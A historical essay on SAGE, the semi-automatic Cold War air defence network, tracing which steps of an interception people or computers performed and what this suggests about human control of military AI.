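# SAGE and human control of weapons: what the automation of Cold War air defence implies for military AI

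## Air defence before computers and the steps of an engagement

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a computer network that ran the air defence of North America from 1958 into the 1980s. It was built to meet a Soviet attack, which never came. Radars sent their reports over telephone lines to large computers, which combined them into one picture of the sky. Air Force officers at consoles could use that picture to send fighters and missiles against approaching bombers.

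People now cite SAGE in arguments about artificial intelligence in weapons. They argue, roughly, that SAGE took people out of the engagement loop and that AI will likewise remove the people who approve attacks today. Their evidence is that operators at first picked out targets on a screen by hand, but the computers later sent steering commands straight to the autopilots of fighters, "without operator intervention". An engagement here means the sequence from detecting an aircraft to attacking it and judging the result. The engagement loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting within that sequence, and a person or a machine may do each part of it.

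That claim includes both history and a forecast, and there are already reasons to be careful about the history. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019), a dissertation on American nuclear command systems, describes computers that "assisted human operators". *The Emerging Shield* (*Air University Quarterly Review* staff, 1956), published two years before SAGE entered service, includes a chart with a panel headed "Man Decides". The panel left people to decide whether to intercept, with which weapons and tactics, and from which bases. Because the chart predates SAGE's operation, it can only show what the Air Force intended. Establishing what the machines actually took over requires knowing what people did before the machines arrived.

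### Ground-controlled interception by hand

A fighter pilot flying at night or in cloud is unlikely to find a bomber without help. In ground-controlled interception, people on the ground watch both aircraft on radar and tell the pilot where to fly. Britain built the first national system of this kind before the Second World War, using telephones and map tables, and the American system of 1950 still worked on the same principle.

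Air defence before computers centred on radar stations. The Air Force called the main ones Air Defense Direction Centers, a name it later gave to the much larger SAGE buildings. RAND's *Air Defense Study* (1951), written for the Air Force, describes the control room of a station in a busy region. Four operators watched radar scopes for spots of light that indicated aircraft. When an operator saw one, he telephoned its position to a plotter, who marked it from behind a large vertical board. Keesler Technical Training Center's *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a textbook for Air Force students, adds that the operator gave the position as a range and an azimuth (a distance and a compass bearing) and kept calling out changes as the aircraft moved. Other plotters had telephone lines to neighbouring stations and marked the aircraft reported from there. The row of marks was the aircraft's track,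 the running record of its position, height, speed and heading that SAGE would later keep in a computer's memory.

Other people added information that the marks could not show. Height operators used a separate radar to measure altitude. Someone estimated how many aircraft a spot represented, and in some rooms a scope operator did this as a second job. An identification section compared each track with the flight plans on file. All of this went up on a second board, the "tote board", and a third set of boards showed the weather and which fighters were ready.

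The senior director sat where he could see all the boards. He decided what to do about a track and told one of his directors to attack it with a particular flight of fighters. In the Keesler textbook, the order to launch comes from a higher control center responsible for several stations, which called the airbase and then informed the station. The two accounts are consistent if the higher headquarters ordered fighters into the air and the station chose which fighter went after which bomber, though practice probably varied. One controller with a radar scope and a radio then handled the interception. He watched the fighter and the bomber on his scope, worked out a course that would bring them together, and radioed it to the pilot.

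Running one such station day and night took about 42 officers and 345 airmen, according to a secret briefing by Air Defense Command (1953), the Air Force command responsible for defending the United States.

### Why the Air Force gave up on it

The manual system could handle few aircraft at once. RAND put the capacity of the scope operators and plotters at 10 to 20 simultaneous tracks, depending on their skill. The *Review*'s staff estimated that a single controller could manage about two interceptions at a time. But the radar area around New York held 390 aircraft at the daily peak, three in the afternoon. When RAND modelled a raid of 400 bombers, the most crowded station, near Youngstown, Ohio, had 485 tracks overhead: 152 bombers, 137 fighters and 196 aircraft of ordinary traffic.

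RAND offered that last figure as a maximum and expected the authorities to ground or divert civil flights once they knew a raid was coming. Bombers in tight formation might also have appeared as fewer tracks than there were aircraft. But the bombers and fighters over Youngstown alone come to 289, more than fourteen times what the best crews could plot. RAND also looked at cheaper remedies, including a device that photographed the radar screen and projected the image onto a glass table, where plotters could mark it directly. Preliminary tests suggested that it would let the same number of plotters handle two to four times as many tracks, which would still have limited a station to 80 at most.

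An operator who was tired, distracted or confused by other traffic might also miss a spot, and even if he noticed it, the report might never reach the board. In British exercises whose results RAND collected, the radar network detected 62 of 72 raids by single Lincoln bombers at medium altitude, but only 58 of 153 raids that came in below 200 feet. Low-flying aircraft were hard to detect mainly because radar beams travel in straight lines and the earth curves away beneath them. Better data handling would not have solved this without more radars, which would have meant more reports for the plotters.

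Delay was another problem. Air Defense Command expressed the whole task as a condition on time. The defence had to identify, intercept and destroy a bomber in less time than the bomber took to fly from where it was first detected to the bomb release line, the point from which it could hit its target. Faster bombers leave less time, so a bomber detected 200 miles short of that line gives the defence 40 minutes at 300 miles an hour but only 20 at 600. Each spoken handover from operator to plotter to director used up some of those minutes. In Britain's wartime system the picture on the map could be five minutes old, and in that time a propeller bomber at 225 miles an hour moves about 19 miles and a jet at 600 moves 50.

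Jet speeds also left the controller only one chance to position a fighter. A wartime controller who put a fighter in the wrong place could usually send it round again, but by 1956 the *Review*'s staff described precise positioning for a single pass "with no mistakes allowed". If the battle drifted into the next station's area, the controller had to describe the whole situation to that station by voice.

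The atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union first tested in August 1949, made these weaknesses intolerable. A handful of bombers that a wartime defence would have dismissed as a nuisance raid could now destroy cities. RAND assumed that about 100 bombs might be available for an attack on the United States in 1953 and estimated that, with no defence, they could destroy between 5 and 10 million homes. The bomber expected to carry them was still the Tu-4, a propeller-driven copy of the American B-29, but in 1950 the Air Force was already planning for atomic attack by Soviet jet bombers, which were still only a forecast.

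By then, according to the Keesler textbook, tests had indicated that voice reports and hand plotting could not keep an accurate picture during a large attack. The Air Force turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose scientists proposed feeding the radar data directly into digital computers. However, computers could not remove every delay. Outside duty hours, Air Defense Command needed at least an hour and a half to get its full force into action, largely because crews could not find family housing near their bases and many had to drive 20 to 40 miles.

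### Eight steps

Air Defense Command divided air defence into four basic actions: detection, identification, interception and destruction. These are too broad for studying human control, because "interception" covers both choosing a fighter and steering it, and the decision to attack does not fall under any single action. Dividing an engagement into eight steps separates all three.

| Step | What it means | Who did it in the manual system |
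|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that an aircraft is there | Scope operators; civilian volunteers on the ground for low-flying aircraft |
| Track | Keep a running record of its movement | Plotters at the board, with height operators |
| Identify | Establish whether it is friendly or hostile | The identification section; a fighter pilot by eye if the records gave no answer |
| Decide to attack | Settle that this aircraft is to come under fire | Officers on the ground, within rules that left part of the judgement to the pilot |
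| Pair | Assign a particular fighter or missile to a particular target | The senior director |
| Steer | Bring the weapon to a position from which it can attack | A controller by voice, and the pilot who flew the course |
| Fire | Release the weapon | The pilot, or in newer fighters a computer on board |
| Assess | Judge whether the attack worked | Control-room operators, who noted kills by hand |

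The steps do not always come in this order. In peacetime a director often had to pair a fighter with a track and steer it there just to find out what the track was, long before anyone could decide to attack.

This happened because identification was the weakest part of the system. An aircraft counted as friendly if it appeared within five minutes and ten miles of the time and place in its flight plan. Many friendly aircraft failed this test. Before the Air Force introduced special approach corridors, about 30 per cent of flights arriving at San Francisco and Los Angeles from overseas were classified as unknown. A fighter pilot could go and look, but might see very little at night, and even by day a Tu-4 looked much like a B-29.

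Since commanders could not trust the identification, the 1951 rules of engagement relied on other grounds for opening fire. RAND lists three: the aircraft was manifestly hostile in intent, it had committed an overt hostile act, or it carried Soviet markings and had arrived without prior arrangement. RAND thought these rules were weak. An attacker could paint over the markings, and by the time a bomber had committed a hostile act it was probably too late to stop it. The fighter pilot had to judge intent, possibly also too late. For the first raid of a war, the decision to attack was therefore split between the officers who sent the fighter and the pilot, who had to decide while flying beside an unknown aircraft. Once a war had begun, the defence would shoot at anything that came in from a hostile direction.

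### In, on and out of the loop

Three standard phrases describe how much control people keep over a weapon. A human is *in the loop* if each attack needs their approval. A human is *on the loop* if the system will attack by itself and they can only stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if they can neither approve nor stop its attacks once the system is switched on.

The phrases describe whole attacks, but the same distinction applies to each step. A step may need a person's action or approval, it may run unless a person interrupts it, or it may run regardless. In the manual system of 1950, nearly every step needed a person, because radar sets and telephones only carried information.

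The exception was firing, which a computer on the aircraft controlled. The F-86D, a single-seat jet fighter that was the mainstay of American air defence by the mid-1950s, attacked bombers from the side with a salvo of unguided rockets. The two aircraft closed so fast that the rockets had to be released at one exact instant, often at a target the pilot could not see. The *Review* describes how the fighter's fire-control computer calculated that instant, released the rockets itself and then signalled the pilot to pull away. Its diagram of such an attack shows the fire-control system also flying the aircraft on its final run.

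Yet people on the ground had detected the bomber, plotted it, chosen the fighter and talked its pilot into position. A human was in the loop for the attack as a whole, but at most on the loop for the release of the rockets, and even that depends on how much time the pilot had to break off. All of this was in use before the first SAGE center opened.

The same split is common in air combat today. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range. The pilot may have seconds to decide and knows the target only through sensors and processors, and computers guide the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful human control. That standard is disputed, but it broadly requires that people know enough about an attack, and have enough power over it, to answer for it. In their example, the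 pilot exercises control by deciding to fire and does not need to steer the missile.

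## What SAGE operators decided with the light gun, 1953–1961

### From one radar to a working center

The MIT scientists had in mind a computer called Whirlwind. MIT engineers had started it for the Navy in the 1940s as part of a simulator that would let a pilot test how an aircraft flew before anyone built it. Other computers of the time worked on mathematical problems, where a late answer was still useful. A simulator has to respond while the pilot is flying it, so Whirlwind's designers put speed and reliability first. Air defence needed both.

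*The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir by one of the project's engineers, dates the first experiment to September 1950. The team sent reports from a radar at Hanscom Field, outside Boston, over commercial telephone lines to the Whirlwind computer in Cambridge. In April 1951 it first demonstrated an automatic interception live. An early program for tracking and directing aircraft had to fit into 256 words of memory.

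The next step was a small working model of an air defence network, the Cape Cod System. It had a long-range radar at South Truro, several short-range radars around New England to cover the gaps, and a control room in Cambridge. The *Air Defense Biweekly Report* (1953) for 10 April reported that the control room was almost ready and that the first five consoles were due that month. The whole system was running by September, and in December it tracked 48 aircraft at once. That was more than twice RAND's limit for a manual crew, although such a crew worked mainly from one station's radars, while the Cape Cod computer combined data from several.

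The 1953 trials were for finding obvious faults. The enlarged system of 1954 was meant to yield statistics on capacity and accuracy, according to IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), a manual for the production computers. American bombers played the enemy, and American fighters flew up to intercept them. Jacobs counts about 5,000 such sorties before the team finished its next model, an experimental SAGE sector with a prototype of the IBM machine.

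The name SAGE dates from the summer of 1954. That January, the Air Force had planned 46 direction centers, each a building from which officers would run one sector's air battle. McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, Air Defense Command's own history of the program, describes the delays that followed, the worst of which came from software. In June 1956 Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT had set up for this work, admitted that the master program was nearly a year late because the laboratory had too few programmers and too little time on the prototype computer. The first center, at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, therefore opened in July 1958 instead of July 1957. The Air Force eventually completed 22 centers, by Volmar's count.

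### From radar to console

An early direction center was a four-storey blockhouse 150 feet square. Two identical computers filled the second floor, one running the air battle and the other standing by to take over within seconds. The operators worked on the fourth floor.

A telephone line could not carry a whole radar picture, so equipment at each radar site picked out the aircraft and sent only their positions. Casteel describes the method in *Recollections of the SAGE System*. He maintained this equipment from 1960, later ran a computer maintenance crew, and wrote from memory some forty years afterwards. As a radar antenna turns, an aircraft reflects several pulses in a row. The equipment divided distance into quarter-mile steps and, at each step, compared the echoes from the last seven to nine pulses. A run of echoes marked one edge of a target, and the end of the run marked the other.

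The aircraft's true direction lay halfway between the two edges. To find it, the system used a counter that advanced at half speed while the beam crossed the aircraft and at full speed afterwards. If the beam took 8 units of rotation to cross the aircraft and the antenna then turned another 10, the counter would reach 4 + 10 = 14. Subtracting 14 from the antenna's current direction would give the aircraft's true direction.

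Each report reached the direction center as a range *r* and a bearing *θ* measured from that particular radar. The computer converted it into a position on a common map:

- distance east = *r* sin *θ* + the radar's own position east
- distance north = *r* cos *θ* + the radar's own position north

Reports from overlapping radars then fell in the same place, so nobody had to reconcile them by telephone. Casteel gives the maximum load as 16 radars with 500 reports each per 12-second turn of the antenna, which comes to 40,000 conversions a minute. The results went to the consoles, where the display equipment redrew the screens every two and a half seconds.

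The computer and the radar-site equipment took over from the scope operators and plotters, but people still did two jobs before a report was complete. The first was to remove clutter, the false echoes from hills and buildings. An operator looked at a screen showing everything the radar returned and painted over the areas to exclude. A light sensor above the screen passed on only what it could detect, so a real aircraft under the paint never reached the computer. At Mount Hebo in Oregon, where Casteel served, operators kept much of the central area painted out until a better radar arrived, so they had decided before any bomber appeared that the computer would receive no reports from there.

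The second job was measuring height. When the direction center needed an aircraft's altitude, its computer sent a request that turned a separate height-finding antenna towards the aircraft. A person at the radar site then lined up a cursor with the middle of the echo, and the equipment sent back the corresponding height.

### Pointing at a symbol

The main screen on each console was a round tube 19 inches across that showed a map with symbols for aircraft. Operators often had to tell the computer which symbol they meant, so many consoles had a light gun, a hand-held light sensor with a trigger.

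A light gun works quite differently from a mouse. With a mouse, the computer itself draws the pointer and always has its coordinates. The SAGE gun could not measure where it was pointing. It relied on the fact that the screen drew its symbols one after another, each from a stored message containing that symbol's coordinates. If the sensor picked up a flash at a particular instant, the gun had to be pointing at whatever the screen was drawing at that instant. Casteel describes the sequence:

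1. The operator aimed with the help of a small red circle of light that the gun projected onto the screen, and squeezed the trigger.
2. The circuit waited until the next bright symbol appeared where the gun was pointing.
3. The flash opened an electronic gate, which copied that symbol's message, including its coordinates and type, into a part of memory reserved for that gun.
4. A flag alerted the program that someone had used the gun. The program then read the switches on that console to find out what the operator wanted done.

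The light gun worked only on the newest radar return from an aircraft and the dot marking the position of an existing track, because no other symbols were bright enough.

Squeezing the trigger selected an aircraft, and the switches supplied the instruction. With one setting the operator started a track. Another use, according to the caption to a weapons director's console in the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, was to give an aircraft an identification number. Jacobs recalls that one of the gun's first uses was to attach facts such as identity, altitude and armament to a position on the Cape Cod screens. Whether a squeeze had anything to do with an attack depended on who was holding the gun and how he had set his switches.

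### Starting a track and naming it

The fullest statement of what the designers wanted people to do is *Sage*, a late 1957 paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington that direction centers later gave to visitors. More than a hundred officers and airmen at each center controlled the air defence of a sector. Surveillance, identification, weapons control and sector command had separate rooms, and one room might need up to 50 operators.

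Surveillance operators started the tracks. Their screens showed the returns from the last seven turns of the antenna, oldest first, so a moving aircraft left a crawling trail of dots. An operator who judged that a trail was an aircraft pointed the light gun at its newest dot and gave it a track number. The computer then kept the track up to date. The gun also worked on the dots of existing tracks, so an operator could return to a track later, presumably including to correct it when the computer had attached it to the wrong return.

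A new track counted as "unknown" and went to the identification room. IBM's manual lists three ways of resolving it:

- **Coded radio reply.** Friendly military aircraft could carry equipment that answered a radar signal with a code. This identified the aircraft automatically, and nobody at the center had to do anything more.
- **Approach corridor.** Aircraft arriving over the coast had to use set corridors, make prearranged manoeuvres and give check words.
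- **Flight plan.** Staff entered civil and military flight plans into the computer, which compared them with the radar tracks continuously. The program counted each departure from the planned course and alerted the staff every time.

Casteel says the identification section made the comparison with flight plans, as it had in the manual system, while IBM says the computer did. Most likely the computer did the routine matching and people handled what it could not settle. This fits the designers' description of identification as a "tactical judgment" that required an operator.

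If a track remained unidentified, the center could send a fighter to look at it. In Casteel's account, someone might declare the track hostile only after that, at which point interception "would commence in earnest", but he is vague about when this happened and who decided. The equipment could clear an aircraft as friendly on its own, but an operator had to judge whether to treat one as an enemy. A mistake by the machine alone was therefore more likely to let a bomber through than to start an attack on an airliner. This protection was only partial, because if an airliner wasn't matched to its flight plan, the center could still send a fighter after it, and the missing match could mislead a frightened officer.

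### Choosing a weapon, and refusing one

Weapons controllers ran every interception, whether to identify an aircraft or to shoot it down. They worked under a weapons director and a senior director. A higher-level combat center supervised several sectors, allocated weapons among them and set their state of alert.

The computer helped operators make these decisions. Airbases reported which aircraft were ready, and the program counted the weapons the center had already committed. It could also show where a fighter would meet its target. According to IBM's manual, the computer alerted people to actions they needed to take and displayed "possible recourses for action". Someone had decided in advance which actions the program should offer. In present-day terms, SAGE was a decision-support system, software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions for a person to approve.

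The design suggests that an operator could refuse a recommendation. Everett and colleagues reserved the "deployment and commitment" of weapons for people, and a list of possible actions has no effect until someone picks one. Refusing required no special procedure, because an officer could choose a different option or do nothing. Cold War Radar's *People under SAGE*, a history of the Canadian radar stations, also describes humans making the decisions on the basis of the computer's assessment. It is much harder to establish how often officers departed from that assessment, and a right to refuse gives people less control than it appears to if they seldom use it.

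The computer could also reject an operator's action. Each console could have a second, smaller screen for text, which was used, among other things, to show the operator why his action had been rejected. Everett and colleagues give no examples. The rejected actions were most likely entries the program could not carry out, so this was probably closer to an error message than to a machine overruling an officer. The computer could force urgent displays onto a screen without being asked, so it had some influence over what an officer paid attention to, even where the decision was his alone.

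The officer also depended on the computer for his facts. The designers considered its ability to "summarize and filter" as important as its ability to store the whole picture. An operator could choose which categories of information to see, including the radar returns underneath a track, so he could partly check the computer's work. But those returns had come through the same radar-site equipment and painted screens. The senior director of a manual station had likewise relied on his plotters' boards, but he could ask a plotter what had happened. In SAGE, much of the filtering followed rules that programmers had written long before and that few officers could have read.

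### Jobs lost and jobs created

The machine did away with some jobs altogether and split others in two.

| Work in a manual station | Under SAGE |
|---|---|
| Scope operator telephones positions to a plotter | Equipment at the radar site sends them automatically |
| Plotter marks the position on a board | The computer stores it and the consoles display it |
| Operator decides that a spot of light is an aircraft | A surveillance operator still decides, with the light gun |
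| Height operator reads altitude | Still a person, at the computer's request |
| Clerk compares a track with flight plans | The computer compares; staff deal with the exceptions |
| Teller describes a track to the next station by voice | Computers exchange the data; operators manage the handover |
| Senior director surveys the boards and picks a fighter | Officers choose at consoles, with options on the screen |

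Some plotting was still done by hand. IBM's list of a combat center's activities includes manual plotting of reports from the distant early-warning radars in the far north.

The reduction in staff from the change is hard to estimate. The 387 people at a manual station covered all its shifts, while the hundred or more in a direction center were probably a single shift, since Casteel remembers about a hundred consoles. But that shift covered a sector that had previously needed several stations. The radar stations also stayed open and kept their maintenance staff. In Canada, the Cold War Radar history records fewer Fighter Control Operators from the early 1960s. Those who remained became Air Defence Technicians, and some other trades disappeared.

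Many of the new jobs did not involve directing the battle. Clerks transferred flight plans, weather reports and airbase status, which arrived by teletype or telephone, onto punched cards. Maintenance crews worked in shifts around the clock on a machine with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. Programming grew most. In his foreword to Jacobs's memoir, Everett recalls fewer than a hundred people at Lincoln Laboratory preparing programs for the prototype. A new company, the System Development Corporation, then added thousands of recruits, most of whom had never programmed before. The programmers took no part in any engagement, yet they determined how the computer would match a flight plan and what it would offer a weapons controller.

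### Why it was only semi-automatic

In April 1947 the staff of the Army Air Forces, which became the independent Air Force later that year, reportedly called for automatic equipment that would detect aircraft by radar and relay the reports to a control system able to function without people. They clearly wanted detection and reporting to be automatic, but it is unclear whether they also wanted the system to make decisions without people, which would have been a much larger aim.

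Within five years engineers at MIT were thinking of people and computers as partners. *The Application of a High Speed Digital Computer* (1952), a report from the Whirlwind project on civil air traffic control, treats "semi-automatic systems using both men and machines" as an established idea and notes that the two could communicate directly in many ways. This was more than two years before SAGE had its name. Some of the same people worked on both air traffic control and air defence. David Israel, who wrote the early air defence programs for Whirlwind, had done his thesis on air traffic control.

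The Air Force, meanwhile, was arguing about whether to automate even the tracking. McMullen recounts that a group of scientists who met in the summer of 1952 recommended "fully automatic communications" for controlling air defence. General Benjamin Chidlaw, the head of Air Defense Command, thought such a highly automated system was too far off. For the next few years he preferred a rival design from the University of Michigan, in which an operator followed each aircraft by moving a cursor with a tracking ball, and an analog computer predicted where the next radar return would appear. Its supporters argued that the human eye was better than a machine at telling an aircraft from noise.

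The command that would have to use the system in combat therefore wanted less automation than the scientists did. The SAGE design partly reflected Michigan's argument, since a surveillance operator still picked out the trail of dots by eye before the computer began to follow it.

The Air Force settled on the MIT system in May 1953. The general who informed Chidlaw wrote that he would not list the reasons. Jacobs gives two. MIT had live demonstrations while Michigan had only a design on paper, and MIT's president had put the institute's prestige at stake by offering to withdraw if the Air Force meant to choose Michigan. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015) opens with a joke by George Valley, the physicist who first proposed the system, that anyone who believed SAGE won on excellence alone might also buy the Brooklyn Bridge. Volmar goes further and treats the whole program as a series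 of decisions in which solutions and problems arose separately and met partly by chance. If he is right, there may never have been a single considered decision about human control behind the split between people and machines in SAGE.

Sources differ on what the "semi-automatic" in SAGE's name refers to. Casteel traces "semi-automated" to the operator at the radar site who read off the height. He probably had in mind the "Semi-Automatic Height Finding equipment" that McMullen lists among the radar-site apparatus. But IBM's manual applies the word to data processing and weapons control throughout the system, and that broader meaning fits the 1952 report better.

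Everett and colleagues gave three reasons for keeping people in SAGE. Operators could pass on the computer's results by telephone or radio where automatic links were unnecessary, too expensive or not feasible. They could recognise some patterns faster and more meaningfully than "any of our present computers". Most important, they had to make tactical judgements, above all in identifying aircraft and committing weapons.

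The first two reasons depended on the technology of 1957 and would weaken as it improved. It is less clear whether the third did. The designers introduced all three as examples of tasks "better performed by the man", so the case for human judgement also rested on performance, and a better computer could in principle overturn it. They did not argue that an officer ought to commit weapons even if a machine could judge equally well. They may have thought this too obvious to state, since they were writing for an Air Force in which committing weapons was an officer's job.

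## How the computer came to steer interceptors, 1958–1970s

Once an officer in a direction center had committed a fighter to a target, the pilot needed a course to fly. In the manual system, a controller gave it by voice. A SAGE computer could calculate the course and send it to the fighter over a data link, a radio channel that carries coded commands instead of speech. If the pilot had connected his autopilot to the link, the aircraft turned and climbed as the commands came in. People describe this arrangement as steering "without operator intervention".

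Odle (2021), in *Serving on a SAGE Combat Crew*, gives a weapons controller's reasons for preferring the data link to speech. Soviet crews could listen to voice radio and work out what the defence was doing, or they could jam it. Talking also took time, so a controller who talked less could handle more aircraft.

### A message for one aircraft

The most detailed descriptions of the link concern the F-106, a supersonic jet that reached Air Defense Command in 1959. Its MA-1 electronics included a digital computer that served the radar, navigation, autopilot and weapons. *Flight Controls, MA-1, SAGE*, a page on the F-106 Delta Dart website for people who flew and maintained the aircraft, explains how commands passed from the ground computer to the one on board.

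The pilot tuned a receiver to a SAGE frequency and set one of 32 addresses for his aircraft. Each coded message from the ground also contained an address. The receiver passed a message to the MA-1 only if the message was valid and the addresses matched. The message contained a commanded heading, altitude and Mach number (speed as a multiple of the speed of sound). The MA-1 displayed all three on the pilot's instruments and could feed the heading and altitude to the autopilot.

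SAGE worked in two modes, and the direction center decided which one applied. In close control, the ground computer solved the whole problem and sent the heading, height and speed to fly. In modified close control, it also sent the target's position and movement, and the F-106's own computer worked out how to approach. The position normally came as X and Y coordinates on SAGE's map. The fighter therefore had to know its own place on that map, which it found from radio beacons, and subtract:

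- distance east to the target = target's X − fighter's X
- distance north to the target = target's Y − fighter's Y

A pilot who had no beacon could ask for the target's position relative to his own aircraft instead.

The control mode affected how much the pilot could choose. A switch on the instrument panel had one setting for maximum range and another for minimum time. In modified close control, this setting shaped the attack that the onboard computer planned, but in close control it made no difference because the attack had already been planned on the ground.

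In *B58 Hustler Intercept*, Perry (2015) passed on to other veterans the story of James Latta, an F-106 pilot. Latta said his squadron always flew in close control, which he thought was a mistake. He recalled that the ground computer could handle only about 125 such interceptions at once, and that the target rarely appeared on his radar where the computer had predicted. The F-106's own computer recalculated about nine times a second, and the target appeared in the middle of the area it predicted. Modified close control would also have let him choose his own attack, and he considered pilots more experienced than most of the people at the consoles.

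Another veteran replied to Latta's story that only a central point could ensure that every bomber had a fighter assigned to it. That is a good reason for assigning fighters from the ground, but modified close control did that too. It does not explain why the ground also needed to plan each approach, and the preference for close control may have been little more than habit.

### Fitting the link to the fighters

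The equipment took years to work properly. McMullen's *History of Air Defense Weapons 1946–1962*, Air Defense Command's official account of its aircraft and missiles, dates the start of development to 1951. In June 1954 the Air Force authorised the purchase of an early receiver for the F-86D, then learned that the receiver was 1,000 cubic inches too big for the space reserved for it. The part that passed ground signals into the aircraft's own systems reached quantity production only in May 1956, more than a year late. Mechanics began installing the link that summer, and F-86Ds fitted with it were redesignated F-86Ls.

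The next fighter, the F-102A, first came off the production line with a data link in February 1958. The data link's early receiver could give false information if the pilot changed frequency in extreme cold. Air Defense Command at first called this fault unacceptable but later tolerated it.

By mid-1959 every F-86L, F-102A and F-101B had a data link, but the 26th Air Division, the first to operate under SAGE, often had to return to voice control. Only 32 per cent of its data-link flights succeeded in January 1959, and 68 per cent did in April. In May General Atkinson, by then head of Air Defense Command, told the Air Force's leadership that he was not insisting that fighters with faulty links be classed as unready. He could be lenient because a controller could still guide the pilot to the target by voice.

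These first links used 25 radio frequencies to stay in contact with the fighters. Their replacement needed only one channel, on which the ground station addressed each fighter or missile in turn. The first SAGE sector began using it in April 1961 and the last in the autumn of 1962. McMullen does not list the F-106, the most automated of the fighters, among the aircraft with the earlier type, and installation of the new type began only in 1961, so the F-106 probably relied on voice instructions for its first two years.

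McMullen records that the MA-1's designers meant it to control the aircraft from just after takeoff to just before landing, while the pilot mainly monitored it. But when the first F-106s arrived, the large map display in front of the pilot was so unreliable that crews disconnected it. Power supply failures affected communications, navigation and landing aids. Air Defense Command had bought the F-106 to find bombers at night and in cloud, but in December 1959 it restricted instrument flying in the aircraft to days when the cloud base was above 2,500 feet and visibility was at least three miles. Three months later it raised the limits to 5,000 feet and five miles.

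### An interception from Duluth

Odle was a weapons controller at the direction center in Duluth, Minnesota, which defended the Great Lakes region. He does not say when he served, but he calls his command Aerospace Defense Command, a name it took in 1968, and lists F-101Bs at Duluth alongside F-106s at two bases in Michigan. These details suggest the early or middle 1970s, so he was probably writing about 45 years later. All the interceptions he describes were practice against friendly aircraft.

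Odle watched the console's screen and made the decisions, while an enlisted technician operated a large panel of switches beside it. A pilot who had just taken off called Odle by radio, and Odle told him the limits of the airspace and the altitude to go to if his radio failed. As the fighter entered the area, Odle told the pilot to "follow dolly", which meant connecting the aircraft's flight controls to the data link. From then on the aircraft responded to what Odle and his technician entered at the console.

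To set up an attack, Odle placed the two aircraft about 25 miles apart with the target 5,000 feet higher, and turned the target onto its final heading. He then told the technician which interceptor to pair with the target, and the kind of attack, altitude and speed. In his example, the fighter was to make a "cutoff" attack at 30,000 feet and Mach 0.93, heading for a point ahead of the target. The technician pressed the buttons and said "Set". Odle aimed the light gun at the target's symbol and squeezed the trigger.

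Setting the switches and squeezing the trigger assigned the interceptor to a target, and the computer then began calculating the interception and broadcasting commands. The pilot had already connected to the data link, but the computer had no interception to calculate until the trigger squeeze added a target.

Odle also told the pilot by voice about the pairing, the kind of attack, whether a second attack from behind was possible, and what heading to fly afterwards. If another fighter was following about 15 miles behind, he told the first to make one pass and keep going, so that the two would not meet behind the target.

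The pilot searched for the target on his own radar and reported when he saw something. Odle told him whether it was the right aircraft. Once the pilot was sure he could finish without the link, he called "Judy", which meant he was taking over the interception and was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart. If he had not called it by the time they were six miles apart, Odle ordered him to break away and come round for an attack from the rear. The computer kept calculating until then, but the controller stopped the attack himself, by voice.

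In a large battle, a weapons director in charge of a team of controllers chose the targets. Odle held that role during one exercise. He assigned targets to the F-106s as they arrived and told the controllers which fighter was going after which bomber.

The link saved less work than one might expect. Odle found that three or four aircraft kept him busy, and in training one of them was usually the target. The *Air University Quarterly Review* had put the limit for a manual controller at about two interceptions. Training added some of the load, because he also had to steer the target and arrange practice for everyone. Controllers also had to complete a set number of interceptions by voice each month. On those flights Odle left out the words "follow dolly", and the pilots followed his spoken instructions throughout.

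### Calculating the course

The calculation that SAGE took over from the controller is easiest to see on a flat map with no wind. Suppose a bomber is 60 nautical miles due north of a fighter and flying east at 480 knots (nautical miles per hour), while the fighter flies at 540 knots. If the pilot heads straight for the bomber, it will have moved on by the time he gets there, and he will end up chasing it.

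He needs a heading that keeps the bomber due north of him while the distance shrinks. For that, the fighter must move east exactly as fast as the bomber does. If *h* is the fighter's heading, measured clockwise from north, then:

- 540 × sin *h* = 480, so *h* is about 063°
- northward speed = 540 × cos 63° ≈ 247 knots
- time to meet = 60 ÷ 247 hours, or about 14.5 minutes

After five minutes both aircraft are 40 miles further east, and the fighter has covered about 21 of the 60 miles north. They are now 39 miles apart. The bomber then turns 30° to the right, onto a heading of 120°. It now moves east at 416 knots and south, towards the fighter, at 240. The same reasoning gives:

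- 540 × sin *h* = 416, so *h* is about 050°
- closing speed = 540 × cos 50° + 240 ≈ 585 knots
- time to meet = 39 ÷ 585 hours, or about 4 minutes

If nobody corrected the fighter's course, it would pass about five miles from the bomber. A controller working from a map five minutes old, as in wartime Britain, might have learned of the bomber's turn only after the two aircraft had passed each other. SAGE received new radar reports about every 12 seconds. It needed more than one report to recognise a turn, but it could still send a new heading in time. With a coupled autopilot, the fighter would begin to turn without anyone speaking.

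The equation has no solution if the bomber's speed across the line between the two aircraft is greater than the fighter's total speed. A bomber crossing at 600 knots would escape a fighter flying at 540, whatever heading the pilot chose. A real interception also had to allow for wind, altitude and the width of each turn, and its purpose was to put the fighter in a position to attack rather than make the two aircraft collide.

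The computer could not begin its calculation without a target, a fighter, a speed and a kind of attack, and in Odle's account people supplied all four. When the bomber turned, the computer changed the fighter's heading but kept the same target, so it depended on the track being right. If the tracking program had confused two aircraft whose paths crossed, the computer would presumably have steered the fighter just as precisely towards the wrong one. This is one reason it mattered that the pilot and controller discussed what the pilot's radar showed.

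### What the pilot still did

Odle writes that he was in essence flying the airplanes from his radar scope, but the aircrew and maintainers describe the pilot as having more jobs than this suggests.

| Part of the interception | Who or what did it in an F-106 |
|---|---|
| Calculate the course | The ground computer in close control; the F-106's computer in modified close control |
| Turn, climb and descend | The autopilot if the pilot had coupled it to the link; otherwise the pilot, following his instruments |
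| Set the speed | The pilot, with the throttle |
| Find the target on radar and lock on | The pilot |
| Select and arm the weapon | The pilot |
| Permit it to fire | The pilot, with the trigger |
| Choose the instant of release | The F-106's computer in most modes |

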